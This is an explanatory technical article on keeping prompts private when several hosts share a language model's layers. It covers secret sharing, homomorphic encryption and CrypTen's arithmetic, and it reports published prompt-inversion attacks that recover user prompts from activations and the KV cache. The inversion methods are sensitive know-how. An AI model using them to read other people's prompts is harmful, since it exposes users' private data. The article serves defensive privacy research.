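# Hiding an LLM's activations from the next host with secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption: what works and what it costs in latency

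## How hosts share a language model, and three ways to compute on hidden data

Collaborative inference means running one large language model on several computers that belong to different people. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through a stack of layers. Each computer, or host, runs a few consecutive layers and sends the result to the next host. This result, called the activation or hidden state, is a list of several thousand numbers for each token. A host can often recover the user's prompt from the activations it receives.

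Two branches of cryptography address this problem. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties together compute a function of data that none of them can see. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets one machine add and multiply numbers while they stay encrypted. Either can in principle handle any computation, but it is much less clear whether they can run a language model at a tolerable speed, because a model also contains steps that are neither additions nor multiplications.

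### Petals and its successors

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that newer ones still use as their baseline. The user's machine (the client) keeps only the embedding table, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, that is under 3% of the weights. The client looks up the vectors for its prompt and sends them to the first host. The hosts run the layers in turn. The client then receives the last layer's output, computes the probabilities of the next token, picks one and starts again.

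People accept this arrangement because a large model doesn't fit in one graphics card's memory. BLOOM takes 352 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which would fill 44 cards of 8 GB each, or 22 after compression to 8 bits. Someone with a single card would usually use offloading instead, which keeps the weights in ordinary memory and copies them to the card for every token. Borzunov and colleagues calculated that this takes at least 5.5 seconds per token for BLOOM. Their system, on 14 small servers spread over Europe and North America, generated 0.83 tokens per second, or about 1.2 seconds per token.

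Smaller models run faster. The Petals project page lists speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of about 5, roughly the speed of human typing. At 5 tokens per second, each token takes 0.2 seconds, which doesn't include any time for hiding the activations from the hosts.

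The practice has continued beyond the first system. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) schedules models of up to tens of billions of parameters across volunteers' machines, and *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes software that can split one model across computers a team already owns. These designs have mostly not addressed privacy. The Petals developers warned in 2022 that hosts of the first layers can recover the input tokens. They told users with sensitive data to use only hosts they trust, and named MPC as a possible future fix.

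### What one layer computes

Hosts divide a model among themselves by transformer layer. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a typical current model, the steps are as follows.

| Step | Computation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normalise the incoming activation | Non-linear |
| 2 | Multiply it by three weight matrices, giving a query, a key and a value for each token | Multiplication by weights |
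| 3 | Multiply each query by the keys of its own and all earlier tokens, giving scores | Product of two activations |
| 4 | Apply softmax to the scores, giving attention weights | Non-linear |
| 5 | Multiply the attention weights by the values and add up | Product of two activations |
| 6 | Multiply by an output matrix and add the layer's original input | Multiplication by weights |
| 7 | Normalise again | Non-linear |
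| 8 | Multiply by a matrix that widens the vector | Multiplication by weights |
| 9 | Apply GELU or SiLU to every number | Non-linear |
| 10 | Multiply by a matrix that narrows the vector and add the input of step 7 | Multiplication by weights |

Some models normalise after each part instead of before it. Llama and similar models use two matrices in step 8, apply SiLU to one of the two results, and multiply it by the other, number by number. This adds another product of activations.

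The right-hand column matters more for cryptography than the order of the steps. When everyone knows the weights, as with an openly published model, multiplying hidden data by them is a sum with known coefficients, which is the easiest operation on hidden data. Many published systems assume a company that wants to keep its weights secret too. If they hide the weights from the machines that compute, these steps also multiply two hidden values. Steps 3 and 5 do so whether or not the weights are public. The non-linear steps are harder still because they need exponentials, divisions and square roots.

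Softmax turns a list of scores z into positive weights that add up to one:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In practice, programs first subtract the largest score from every score. This prevents the exponentials from overflowing and leaves the result unchanged, but finding the maximum requires comparing numbers, which is hard when they are hidden. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026), which compares MPC and HE on the same hardware, attributes under 20% of the MPC overhead to this step when inputs are processed one at a time. Finding an exact maximum under HE took so much computation that the HE system in the comparison subtracts a constant instead.

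Layer norm brings the d numbers of one token's activation to a common scale. With μ as their mean and σ² as their variance,

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

where γ and β are learned weights and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √((1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ² + ε)

The sum of squares adds little overhead, but the inverse square root is difficult to compute, even though each token needs only one per normalisation.

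GELU acts on each number separately. It passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero:

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x) = (x/2) · (1 + erf(x/√2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and erf is the error function, which can't be computed exactly with a finite number of additions and multiplications. SiLU has a similar curve and a simpler formula, x / (1 + exp(−x)).

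### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A model works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in a single pass and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens, one per pass. Each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the hosts store the earlier keys and values in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. This cache takes 9.6 GB for a 2,048-token text in a model the size of GPT-3, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023). Tong and colleagues describe prefill as limited by arithmetic and decoding as limited by how fast the card can read its memory.

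Both phases are hard to run privately. In prefill the hidden tables are big, because a 128-token prompt gives up to 16,384 scores for each attention head, and a layer has dozens of heads. In decoding each head has at most one score per token so far, but the hosts have to repeat the whole exchange of messages for every new token. A benchmark that reports one pass over 128 tokens measures prefill, and is little guide to how fast the system writes an answer. A protocol that hides the activations also has to hide the cache for as long as the conversation lasts, because the keys and values in it are just activations multiplied by public matrices.

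### What a host may learn, and how it may behave

The next host should learn nothing about the prompt from the messages it receives, so no feasible analysis of them should distinguish one prompt from another. Their size usually still reveals the number of tokens. The weights need no protection, but the answer needs as much as the prompt because each generated token goes back into the first layer at the next step.

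Whether a protocol reaches this goal depends on how the hosts behave. An honest-but-curious host follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. The attacker in Qu and colleagues' work is of this kind. It computes its layers correctly, passes on the correct activation and keeps a copy. A malicious host may deviate from the protocol in any way, for instance by altering an activation to steer the generated text. A protocol that is safe against honest-but-curious hosts can return wrong answers and leak hidden data if a host is malicious.

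Many protocols also assume non-collusion, meaning that hosts holding different pieces of the data do not combine them. This is a strong assumption when the hosts are volunteers, because one person can register several machines under different names.

The client can't fix this alone either. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for models offered as a service and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without the provider's cooperation. Similarly, the hosts in collaborative inference have to run the protocol.

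### Three ways to compute on hidden data

**Secret sharing** splits each number into random-looking pieces, called secret shares, that reveal the number only when combined. The client gives one share to each of two or more hosts, the hosts compute on their shares, and the client combines the results at the end. The hosts must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers or compute a non-linear step. In Petals, one host runs its layers, passes the result on and waits, whereas secret sharing requires two or three hosts to run the same layers side by side and exchange messages several times within each layer. Public weights make this possible because every host may hold a copy. The data stays hidden only if the hosts don't collude by combining their shares.

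**Homomorphic encryption** leaves the chain of hosts as it is. The client encrypts its vectors with a key that only it holds, the hosts compute on the ciphertext, and the client decrypts the result. No host has to trust another, and hardly any communication is needed beyond sending the input and output. However, the method requires a lot of computation. According to Huang and colleagues, a ciphertext can be thousands of times larger than the number inside it, and hosts have to replace functions such as softmax with polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. Each operation also adds noise, which the host must periodically clear in a computationally heavy step called bootstrapping. A scheme that allows computations of any length is called fully homomorphic encryption (FHE).

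**Function secret sharing** splits the function instead of the data. Each of two parties receives a key representing its part of a function, such as a comparison, and evaluates that part alone to get a share of the result. The technique is a form of MPC, and systems combine it with ordinary secret sharing, which handles the multiplications by weights. Most of the cryptographic work happens in an offline phase, before the prompt arrives, so the online phase that follows needs few messages. But someone has to generate and deliver the keys, and each key works only once. Huang and colleagues found that this preparation involves gigabytes of data and that many earlier evaluations left it out.

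### Where the time goes

One formula covers all three techniques, and unprotected inference as well:

time = rounds × network round-trip time + bytes sent ÷ bandwidth + computation

A round is one exchange of messages that must finish before the computation can continue. The formula is approximate because a round takes only half a round trip when two hosts send to each other at the same time, and a well-built program can compute during some of the waiting.

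Ordinary collaborative inference fits it well. Borzunov and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B on three servers in 2023 and reached 2.29 tokens per second with a round-trip time under 5 milliseconds. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s made no difference, because a single token's activation is only kilobytes in size. Raising the round-trip time to 100 milliseconds cut the speed to 1.57 tokens per second. This added 0.2 seconds per token, which matches four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds each (one from the client to the first server, two between servers, and one back to the client).

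Bandwidth starts to matter when hosts process more tokens at once. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) processed 32 texts at once on a 30-billion-parameter model and sent 416 KB from each host to the next. The transfer took 10 milliseconds in a data centre and 58 milliseconds between sites in three US states, where it made up more than half of the total time.

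Cryptographic protocols need far more rounds than this. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) gives unusually clean figures for a small model that two servers run to predict whether a drug binds to a protein. The figures cover several versions, which differ in what is secret and in whether the servers compare hidden numbers by the standard method, which works through the bits of each number, or by function secret sharing. The table applies the formula to those figures for three networks, leaving out computation time. Two are the local network and the slow wide-area network that Huang and colleagues assumed. The third, which falls between them, is the wide-area network in *FuseFSS* (2026), a system for private language-model inference.

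| What is secret, and method of comparison | Rounds | MB per server | 0.02 ms, 1 GB/s | 4 ms, 400 MB/s | 70 ms, 70 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, protein and weights; bit by bit | 1,727 | 481 | 0.5 s | 8.1 s | 128 s |
| Drug, protein and weights; function secret sharing | 90 | 41.5 | 0.04 s | 0.5 s | 6.9 s |
| Drug only; bit by bit | 1,549 | 13.2 | 0.04 s | 6.2 s | 109 s |
| Drug only; function secret sharing | 37 | 0.5 | 0.001 s | 0.15 s | 2.6 s |

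The rows where only the drug is secret are the closest match to a language model with public weights. They also use a model redesigned for the purpose, so the saving doesn't come from public weights alone. The number of bytes sent falls by a factor of 36, but the number of rounds hardly changes, and rounds account for nearly all the time over a long-distance link. A language model would incur a larger delay of this kind for every token it generates.

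Researchers call both of the networks in the last two columns wide-area networks, but the figures differ by a factor of up to 18, so a latency reported "over WAN" means little without the round-trip time. The local-network column is the least relevant to hosts run by strangers. Huang and colleagues regard such results as an optimistic reference point, because it is difficult to guarantee that servers in the same building, perhaps controlled by one provider, won't collude. Hosts independent enough to trust with separate shares will often be far apart, and then every round takes tens of milliseconds.

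## Recovering a prompt from the activations passed between hosts

Delays of this size are justified only if a host can read the prompt from the vectors it receives. The first host in Petals can do so by looking up each vector in the public embedding table. Later hosts receive vectors that dozens of layers have already mixed and transformed, so it is less obvious that they can still recover the prompt.

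Qu and colleagues tested the harder case by splitting Llama-65B, an open model with 80 layers, evenly between four participants. The first was the client, so no host saw the embeddings. One of the three hosts was the honest-but-curious attacker, which had unlimited time to work on its copy of the activation. The attack was hardest from the last host, which had to work back through 60 layers. The test used 150 prompts each from airline reviews, medical texts and European Court of Human Rights cases.

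### Searching for a text that fits

A model has no secret key. Anyone with the weights can guess a prompt, run the earlier layers on it and compare the result with the recorded activation. If E is the embedding table, F the layers before the attacker and A the recorded activation, the attacker wants the text x that minimises

‖F(E(x)) − A‖²

An attacker can search for the prompt one token at a time, because the activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker tries every token in the first position, keeps the one whose activation best matches the observed one, and goes on to the second. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes at most 32,000 trials per position, whereas trying every possible ten-token prompt would take about 10⁴⁵. Qu and colleagues still considered the token-by-token search too slow for a model of this size, so they shortened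 the list of candidates first.

To do so, they replaced the tokens with vectors v that can take any value, and adjusted these step by step in the direction that brings the activation closer to A. Many vectors that correspond to no real text also give nearly the right activation, so they added a penalty for straying from the vectors of real tokens:

‖F(v) − A‖² + λ · Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖²

The sum is over positions i, the minimum is over all tokens t, and λ is the weight of the penalty. After 2,000 steps, the attacker takes the ten tokens nearest to each vector, adds ten likely next tokens predicted by a smaller language model, and tests only these candidates against the recorded activation.

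The shortlist contained the right token 89.5% of the time, and when it did, the final test picked that token in 99.2% of cases. Nearly all the errors therefore occurred because the right token was missing from the shortlist. Without the penalty and the final test, the attack recovered only 38.5% of tokens.

### How much the hosts recovered

The full attack let the last host recover 88.4% of the tokens in the airline reviews, each in its correct position. The best earlier method, which trains a separate model to generate text from the activation, recovered 22.8%. Hosts nearer the client recovered slightly more.

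| Attacker | Layers to invert | Tokens recovered | Names and key terms recovered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| First host after the client | 20 | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Second host | 40 | 90.5% | 68.8% |
| Last host | 60 | 88.4% | 66.1% |

With five participants, the last host had to invert 64 layers and still recovered 87.5% of the prompt. Names are harder to recover because they often consist of several tokens, all of which must be right. The difficulty depends on the material, and in the medical and court texts the last host recovered over 95% of names and key terms in full.

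In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) extended such attacks to much longer prompts. They recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from Llama-3-8B's middle-layer activations. The recovered text scored 86.9 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missing and wrong tokens. They made the search smaller and more stable by describing each input vector as a mixture of about 4,000 basis vectors instead of choosing among 128,000 tokens.

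Their attack was generally less accurate at deeper layers, but the decline wasn't steady. On short prompts to a 32-layer Llama 2 model, its F1 score fell from 82.6 at layer 8 to 69.1 at layer 16, rose to 75.3 at layer 24, and was still 56.0 at the last layer.

A much simpler attack is enough after only a few layers. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) left out both the penalty and the token-by-token test. Their attack, ActInv, adjusts all the vectors at once until the activation matches, then replaces each with the nearest token. When the client ran the first five layers, ActInv recovered at least 98% of the tokens on six Qwen3 models and 92% to 99% on four Falcon3 models. A client therefore gains almost no privacy by running a few layers itself. The result is weaker evidence about hosts deep in the chain, because Qu and colleagues got their 38.5% at 60 layers with much the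 same method.

### Why the prompt survives so many layers

Fan and Wang base their explanation on a theorem from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). Injective means that different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem is that in a decoder-only model, the standard kind of language model described so far, any two different prompts give different activations at their last token with probability one.

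The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. Every step of the model is a real-analytic (very smooth) function, so this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of falling in. The first case is impossible because one can always construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the zero-probability set either.

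The proof assumes exact arithmetic, random starting weights and smooth activation functions such as GELU. Real models round their numbers, so the researchers also searched directly for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same activation. They compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They also found none in models with weights rounded to 4 bits.

This means the activations still contain the information needed to recover the prompt, but not that anyone can extract it in reasonable time. The theorem also covers only sequences of real tokens, whereas ActInv searches the space between them, where Qu and colleagues found many false matches. The theorem therefore guarantees less for ActInv than Fan and Wang suggest.

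Nikolaou and colleagues' own algorithm, SipIt, follows the theorem more closely. It tests real tokens one position at a time and uses gradients to decide which to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it fully recovered 100 20-token prompts, taking 28 seconds on average. It also fully recovered 10-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. SipIt provably tolerates noise smaller than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens.

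### Noise, rounding and other cheap defences

An obvious defence that takes little compute is to add noise to each activation before sending it. Qu and colleagues had every participant add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.1, the attacker still recovered 87.66% of the tokens. At σ = 1, it recovered 79.5%, and the noise damaged the generated text. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, rose from 4.8 without a defence to 14.2.

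Rounding the activations did no better. With 8 bits per number, the attacker recovered 78.9% of the tokens and perplexity was 10.2. Only the 4-bit setting hid most of the prompt, cutting recovery to 28.9%, but it also raised perplexity to 28.3, too high for a usable answer.

Dong and colleagues found the same problem with a different attack, which trains a second model to translate activations into text. Adding noise to the input embeddings stopped this attack only when the noise was strong enough to reduce Llama 3 to random guessing on a multiple-choice test. Their search-based attack failed even at the weakest noise they added to the activation itself, but this does little to protect the client because the host chooses which attack to run.

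Noise aimed in a particular direction works better. Fan and Wang's defence, PriPert, calculates noise that distorts the reconstructed prompt as much as possible while changing the model's output as little as possible. In their example, the strongest setting made the recovered prompt unreadable and kept the answer on topic, but a medium setting left "scared" and "roller coast" legible. PriPert has no security proof, so a better attack could defeat it.

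Compressed activations also leak prompt tokens. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) compressed each GPT-2 activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. An attacker who knew the compressor and the client's layers recovered an average of 24% to 68% of the tokens, depending on the layer.

Qu and colleagues also considered homomorphic encryption, but only in one paragraph, where they cited an earlier paper and called its overhead prohibitively high. Dong and colleagues dismissed it because of its overhead too. Neither group measured that overhead.

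### What limits the attacks

All the search-based attacks need the weights of the earlier layers, which the attacker already has if the model is openly published. Dong and colleagues' attack was much weaker against a fine-tuned model with unknown weights, with F1 no higher than about 43 on medical prompts. But secret fine-tuning is not a dependable defence. Qu and colleagues recovered 85.4% of the tokens from a fine-tuned 65-billion-parameter model by estimating the unknown weight changes together with the prompt.

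The attacks also need the activations at every position, which a host receives during prefill. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the activations at the last position are enough to identify the prompt, but they left recovering it efficiently from those activations alone to future work.

Computing time is a weaker obstacle. Fan and Wang ran their own attack and those of Qu and Dong on an 8-billion-parameter model, with five layers to invert. Each attack took 7 to 10 minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card. Dong and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter model takes seven times as long and needs ten times the memory. These times would limit a host that wanted to read every prompt passing through it, but not one that saved the activations and attacked only a few users' prompts.

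How much of a prompt can be recovered also depends on the kind of text. Politis and Pappas tested one attack on three kinds of text, using activations from the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers. The attack is a linear formula that maps each activation to a token, with no search afterwards. It recovered every token of synthetic clinical notes, 64.9% of source code and 63.3% of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The clinical notes followed fixed templates, so the perfect score is weak evidence about real patient records.

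The 63.3% is not an upper limit for Wikipedia text either. When Politis and Pappas added a search that checks candidates against the activation, recovery on WikiText-2 rose to 94.2%. The attack recovered only 13.7% of the 32-token passages without any error, which is about what one would expect if each token had an independent 94% chance of being right. An attacker can learn what a message is about despite many errors, but needs every token of a password or an account number.

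Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, inverted the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered the words that carry the content almost perfectly. Most of the errors were in common function words. Their most thorough search recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly, at 27.5 seconds per token.

They also showed that the attacker can tell whether it has recovered the right text without seeing the original prompt. If the text is right, running the model on it reproduces the recorded activation almost exactly. After a wrong token, the mismatch jumps, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten orders of magnitude larger.

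### What a defence has to hide

Protecting only the first activation that leaves the client is not enough, because the last host in Qu and colleagues' test recovered the prompt nearly as well as the first. Every host can also recover the model's answer by matching each new activation against candidate tokens during decoding. The last host doesn't need to search, because it can multiply its output by the public output matrix to get the probabilities of the next token.

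An attacker can also reconstruct the prompt from the KV cache alone, as Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Shadow in the Cache*. In older models such as LLaMA-7B, the matrices that produce the keys and values are square, so an attacker can usually invert them and recover the input of the attention step. In the first layer, that input directly reveals the tokens. Many newer models use smaller key and value matrices that have no inverse. For these, Luo and colleagues guess the next token, compute its key with their own copy of the model and compare it with the cached key, starting with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. This works at any layer. An earlier defence shuffles the cached numbers in a fixed order, which leaves them vulnerable to statistical analysis.

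None of these researchers measured how much the attention scores reveal on their own. But anyone who has the weights and sees the scores can test a guessed text by computing its scores and comparing the two sets. Without a proof that the scores are harmless, it is safer to treat them like the activations.

A defence therefore has to hide every activation, attention score, and cached key and value from every host. This rules out the easiest way to handle the non-linear steps, which is to let a host decrypt the numbers, compute the softmax or normalisation, and encrypt the result.

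## CrypTen: a transformer layer computed on secret shares

Additive secret sharing is the simplest way for hosts to compute on numbers that none of them is allowed to see. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a software framework that applies this method to neural networks. The framework assumes honest-but-curious hosts, and several later projects build on it.

### From one host to a group of hosts

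Each single host is replaced by a group of two or more hosts that together run the same layers, for example layers 21 to 40. For every number in its input, the client sends one share to each host in the first group.

The shares are whole numbers that wrap around at some limit Q. CrypTen uses Q = 2⁶⁴ because processors already compute this way, but this example uses Q = 256 to keep the numbers small. To share x = 7, the client draws a random number, say 200, and subtracts it from 7. The result is −193, which becomes 63 after adding 256. One host gets 200 and the other gets 63. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever x is, so even a host with unlimited computing power learns nothing about x from its share.

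At the end of layer 40, the group has to pass its result to the next group. Each host can split its share again and send one piece to each host in the next group. The first host splits 200 into 90 and 110, and the second splits 63 into 30 and 33. The new hosts add the pieces they receive and hold 120 and 143, which again add up to 7. Only hosts in the same group can then recover the activation by colluding. If the first host instead forwarded its whole share to the first host of the next group, and the second to the second, then the first host of one group and the second host of the next would hold 200 and 63 between them and could recover the 7.

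The systems in this section use the same servers for the whole model, so this chain of groups follows from how secret sharing works, but no one has measured such a design. A group can also have more than two hosts. Knott and colleagues prove that CrypTen hides the data as long as at least one host in the group doesn't collude with the rest.

### Multiplying by a public weight, and by another hidden number

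To multiply x by a public weight of 3, each host multiplies its own share by 3. The first gets 600, which is 88 after wrapping around, and the second gets 189. Their sum is 277, or 21 after wrapping. The hosts don't need to exchange messages to do this multiplication. They don't need to for adding two hidden numbers either, so they can also multiply by a whole matrix of public weights without communicating.

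Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) contains the terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, and neither host holds both factors of either term. The standard solution is a Beaver triple: two random numbers a and b and their product c = ab, which a dealer prepares in advance and splits into shares. The hosts then reveal to each other only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b. Since a and b are random, so are these differences. The product follows from

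xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

For x = 7, y = 5 and the triple 11, 20 and 220, the computation is as follows.

| Value | Host 1 | Host 2 | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 200 | 63 | 7 |
| y | 100 | 161 | 5 |
| a | 30 | 237 | 11 |
| b | 150 | 126 | 20 |
| c | 90 | 130 | 220 |
| d = x − a | 170 | 82 | 252, or −4 |
| e = y − b | 206 | 35 | 241, or −15 |
| Share of xy | 124 | 167 | 35 |

The hosts exchange their shares of d and e in one round, so both learn the two values. Each host then computes its share of the result alone, and only one of them adds d·e. The same method works for whole matrices, using random matrices A and B and their product, so the hosts can multiply all queries by all keys in one round.

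The hosts can use each triple only once. If they masked two secrets with the same a, anyone could subtract the masked values and learn the difference between the secrets. CrypTen gets its triples from a trusted third party, which must not collude with any host. In collaborative inference, the client could supply the triples, because it already knows the prompt, but it would have to send new ones for every pass through the model.

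### Fractions and truncation

Activations and weights are fractions, so the hosts first turn them into whole numbers by multiplying by 2¹⁶ and rounding. For example, 1.5 becomes 98,304. Multiplying two of these numbers gives a result that carries the factor 2¹⁶ twice, so the hosts divide by 2¹⁶ to remove one. This step, called truncation, is also necessary after multiplying by a public weight.

Two hosts can truncate without exchanging messages by each dividing its own share. In the small example, they read numbers above 127 as negative, so the shares of 7 are −56 and 63. Halving them gives −28 and 31, which add up to 3, correct except for rounding. But if the shares are −126 and −123, their sum is −249, which wraps around to 7. Halving these shares gives a sum of about −124 instead of 3.5. This happens for 8 of the 256 ways to split 7.

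The chance of failure is generally about x/Q, or one in 4 billion for a product near 1 in CrypTen's format. However, a 512-token pass through Llama-2-7B, an open model with 32 layers, needs about 700 million truncations for the multiplications by weights alone, and a single failure changes the result by about 4 billion. Knott and colleagues warn that such errors are difficult to debug because no host can detect them from its own share.

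Zhao and Fang (2026) report in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* that local truncation also has a security flaw, and they replaced it in their own tests. With three or more hosts, CrypTen uses another method that takes one round of communication. If two hosts also need an interactive method, multiplying by public weights can no longer be done without communication.

### Comparisons and the maximum

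A host can't tell from its share whether the secret number is negative. If the first host holds 200, the secret number is 7 when the other share is 63, and −7 when the other share is 49. The sign depends on how the bits carry when the two shares are added.

CrypTen therefore makes the hosts do this addition bit by bit on hidden bits. Each host splits the bits of its own share into two sets of random-looking bits and sends one set to the other host. The hosts then run an adder circuit. They can compute an exclusive-or locally, but every AND is a multiplication and needs a message. An adder that works out the carries in parallel takes six rounds for 64-bit numbers, and turning the resulting sign bit back into an ordinary share takes one more. In *MPCFormer*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2022) therefore count seven rounds for a comparison and one for a multiplication.

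To find the largest of many scores, the hosts compare them in pairs, keep the larger of each pair and repeat. For 512 scores, this takes nine levels. Each level needs seven rounds for the comparison and one for selecting the winner, so finding the largest score takes 72 rounds. CrypTen can also compare every score with every other at once. The number of rounds then doesn't depend on the number of scores, but one row of 512 scores requires about 260,000 comparisons instead of 511.

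### Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots

The hosts can add and multiply, so they approximate everything else with these two operations. For the exponential, CrypTen uses

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ᵗ)^(2ᵗ)

To approximate eˣ, the hosts divide x by the public number 2ᵗ, add 1, and square the result t times. With x = −2 and t = 8, this gives 0.1343, while the true value is 0.1353. The eight squarings take eight rounds of communication. The formula fails for very negative numbers. At x = −520, it gives about 2,600, although the true value is practically zero.

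For a reciprocal, the hosts start from a guess y and improve it by Newton's method:

y ← y · (2 − x·y)

For x = 4 and a first guess of 0.1, the successive values are 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499. Each update needs two multiplications, one after the other. The first guess must lie between 0 and 2/x, or the updates move away from the answer, so CrypTen computes it from x as 3e^(0.5−x) + 0.003, which requires another exponential. When x is near 10, this guess is so low that the hosts need nine updates to reach the full precision of the format.

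The inverse square root has a similar formula, with three multiplications per update:

y ← ½ · y · (3 − x·y²)

A guess that is much too low grows by at most 50% in each update. The hosts can't see x to choose a better guess, so they have to run enough updates for any value that might occur. Zhao and Fang found that CrypTen's default settings are accurate only for x between 0.1 and 145.6, and that the inputs in real language models always go beyond this range. They needed 11 updates, starting from a guess of 0.02.

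GELU causes a different problem because CrypTen replaces the error function with the first nine terms of its power series, which Knott and colleagues say converges poorly above 1. At 3, the nine terms add up to about 104, but the true value is almost exactly 1. Later systems use piecewise approximations instead. SiLU is easier because it needs only an exponential and a reciprocal.

### Counting the rounds in one layer

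These pieces are enough to compute a complete layer, including softmax and RMSNorm. The table gives the number of rounds for one layer of a Llama-type model with 512 tokens of context, two hosts, public weights and local truncation. The counts are calculated from the formulas above, not measured.

| Step | Rounds | How they arise |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights | 0 | Each host works on its own share |
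| RMSNorm, twice | 70 | Each time 1 for squares, 33 for 11 Newton updates, 1 for the final product |
| Queries times keys | 1 | One matrix triple |
| Softmax | 107 | 72 for the maximum, 8 for exponentials, 26 for the reciprocal, 1 for the final product |
| Attention weights times values | 1 | One matrix triple |
| SiLU | 26 | 7 for the sign, 8 for the exponential, 8 for the reciprocal, 3 for other products |
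| Product of the two feed-forward branches | 1 | One multiplication per number, all at once |
| Total | 206 | |

With 32 layers, one pass takes about 6,600 rounds. This number hardly depends on how many tokens the hosts process at once, so generating each token of the answer takes nearly as many rounds as processing the whole prompt. If each round takes half a round trip, network delay alone would be almost four minutes per token with a 70-millisecond round trip, 13 seconds with a 4-millisecond round trip, and less than 0.1 seconds within a single building. Unprotected collaborative inference takes about 0.2 seconds per token in total.

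### Measured times

Most published measurements come from fast networks, where the number of bytes matters more than the number of rounds. Li and colleagues used CrypTen to run BERT-base, a 12-layer model that classifies text instead of generating it. They used two cloud machines with one graphics card each and a 10 Gbit/s link. An input of 512 tokens took 59.0 seconds, compared with less than a second without protection.

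| Operation | Time | Share of total | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 40.0 s | 67.8% | 50.3 GB |
| GELU | 11.0 s | 18.6% | 14.8 GB |
| Matrix multiplications | 7.5 s | 12.7% | 3.5 GB |
| Everything else | 0.5 s | 0.8% | not listed |

Communication took 79% of the time. On an ordinary graphics card, the matrix multiplications take longest, so secret sharing reverses the usual order. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) describe the same reversal in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, a review of 62 systems, and consider it the reason most research has gone into approximating the non-linear steps.

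Larger models take minutes or longer. Zhao and Fang report 169.76 seconds for a single pass of Llama-2-7B over 64 tokens on CrypTen, and 428.95 seconds over 512 tokens. They used two A100 graphics cards and a bandwidth of 10 GB/s, far more than volunteers have. *Comet* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports over an hour for the same model to read 512 tokens and write 16 on a 5 Gbit/s link.

The computation itself is also slower, because graphics cards have fast circuits for floating-point numbers but not for 64-bit integers. CrypTen therefore splits each integer into four 16-bit parts and computes ten partial products for every multiplication, or six when it can use three larger parts.

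### Replacing softmax and GELU with squares

Li and colleagues reduce the number of messages by changing the model. Their method, MPCFormer, replaces GELU with a quadratic:

GELU(x) ≈ 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5

In softmax, it replaces the exponential with a square:

softmax(x)ᵢ ≈ (xᵢ + c)² / Σⱼ (xⱼ + c)²

They set c to 5. A square takes one round, and the hosts no longer need to find the maximum because squares don't overflow as easily as exponentials. But these functions are not close to the originals. For scores of 2, 0 and −2, softmax gives weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, whereas the replacement gives 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11. A score of −12 would get the same weight as a score of 2, because both are 7 away from −5.

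The model therefore has to be retrained. Li and colleagues used distillation, training the changed model to reproduce the original's embeddings, attention weights, hidden states and final predictions. They did this separately for each task, making 5 to 50 passes over that task's training data, followed by a shorter stage for the predictions.

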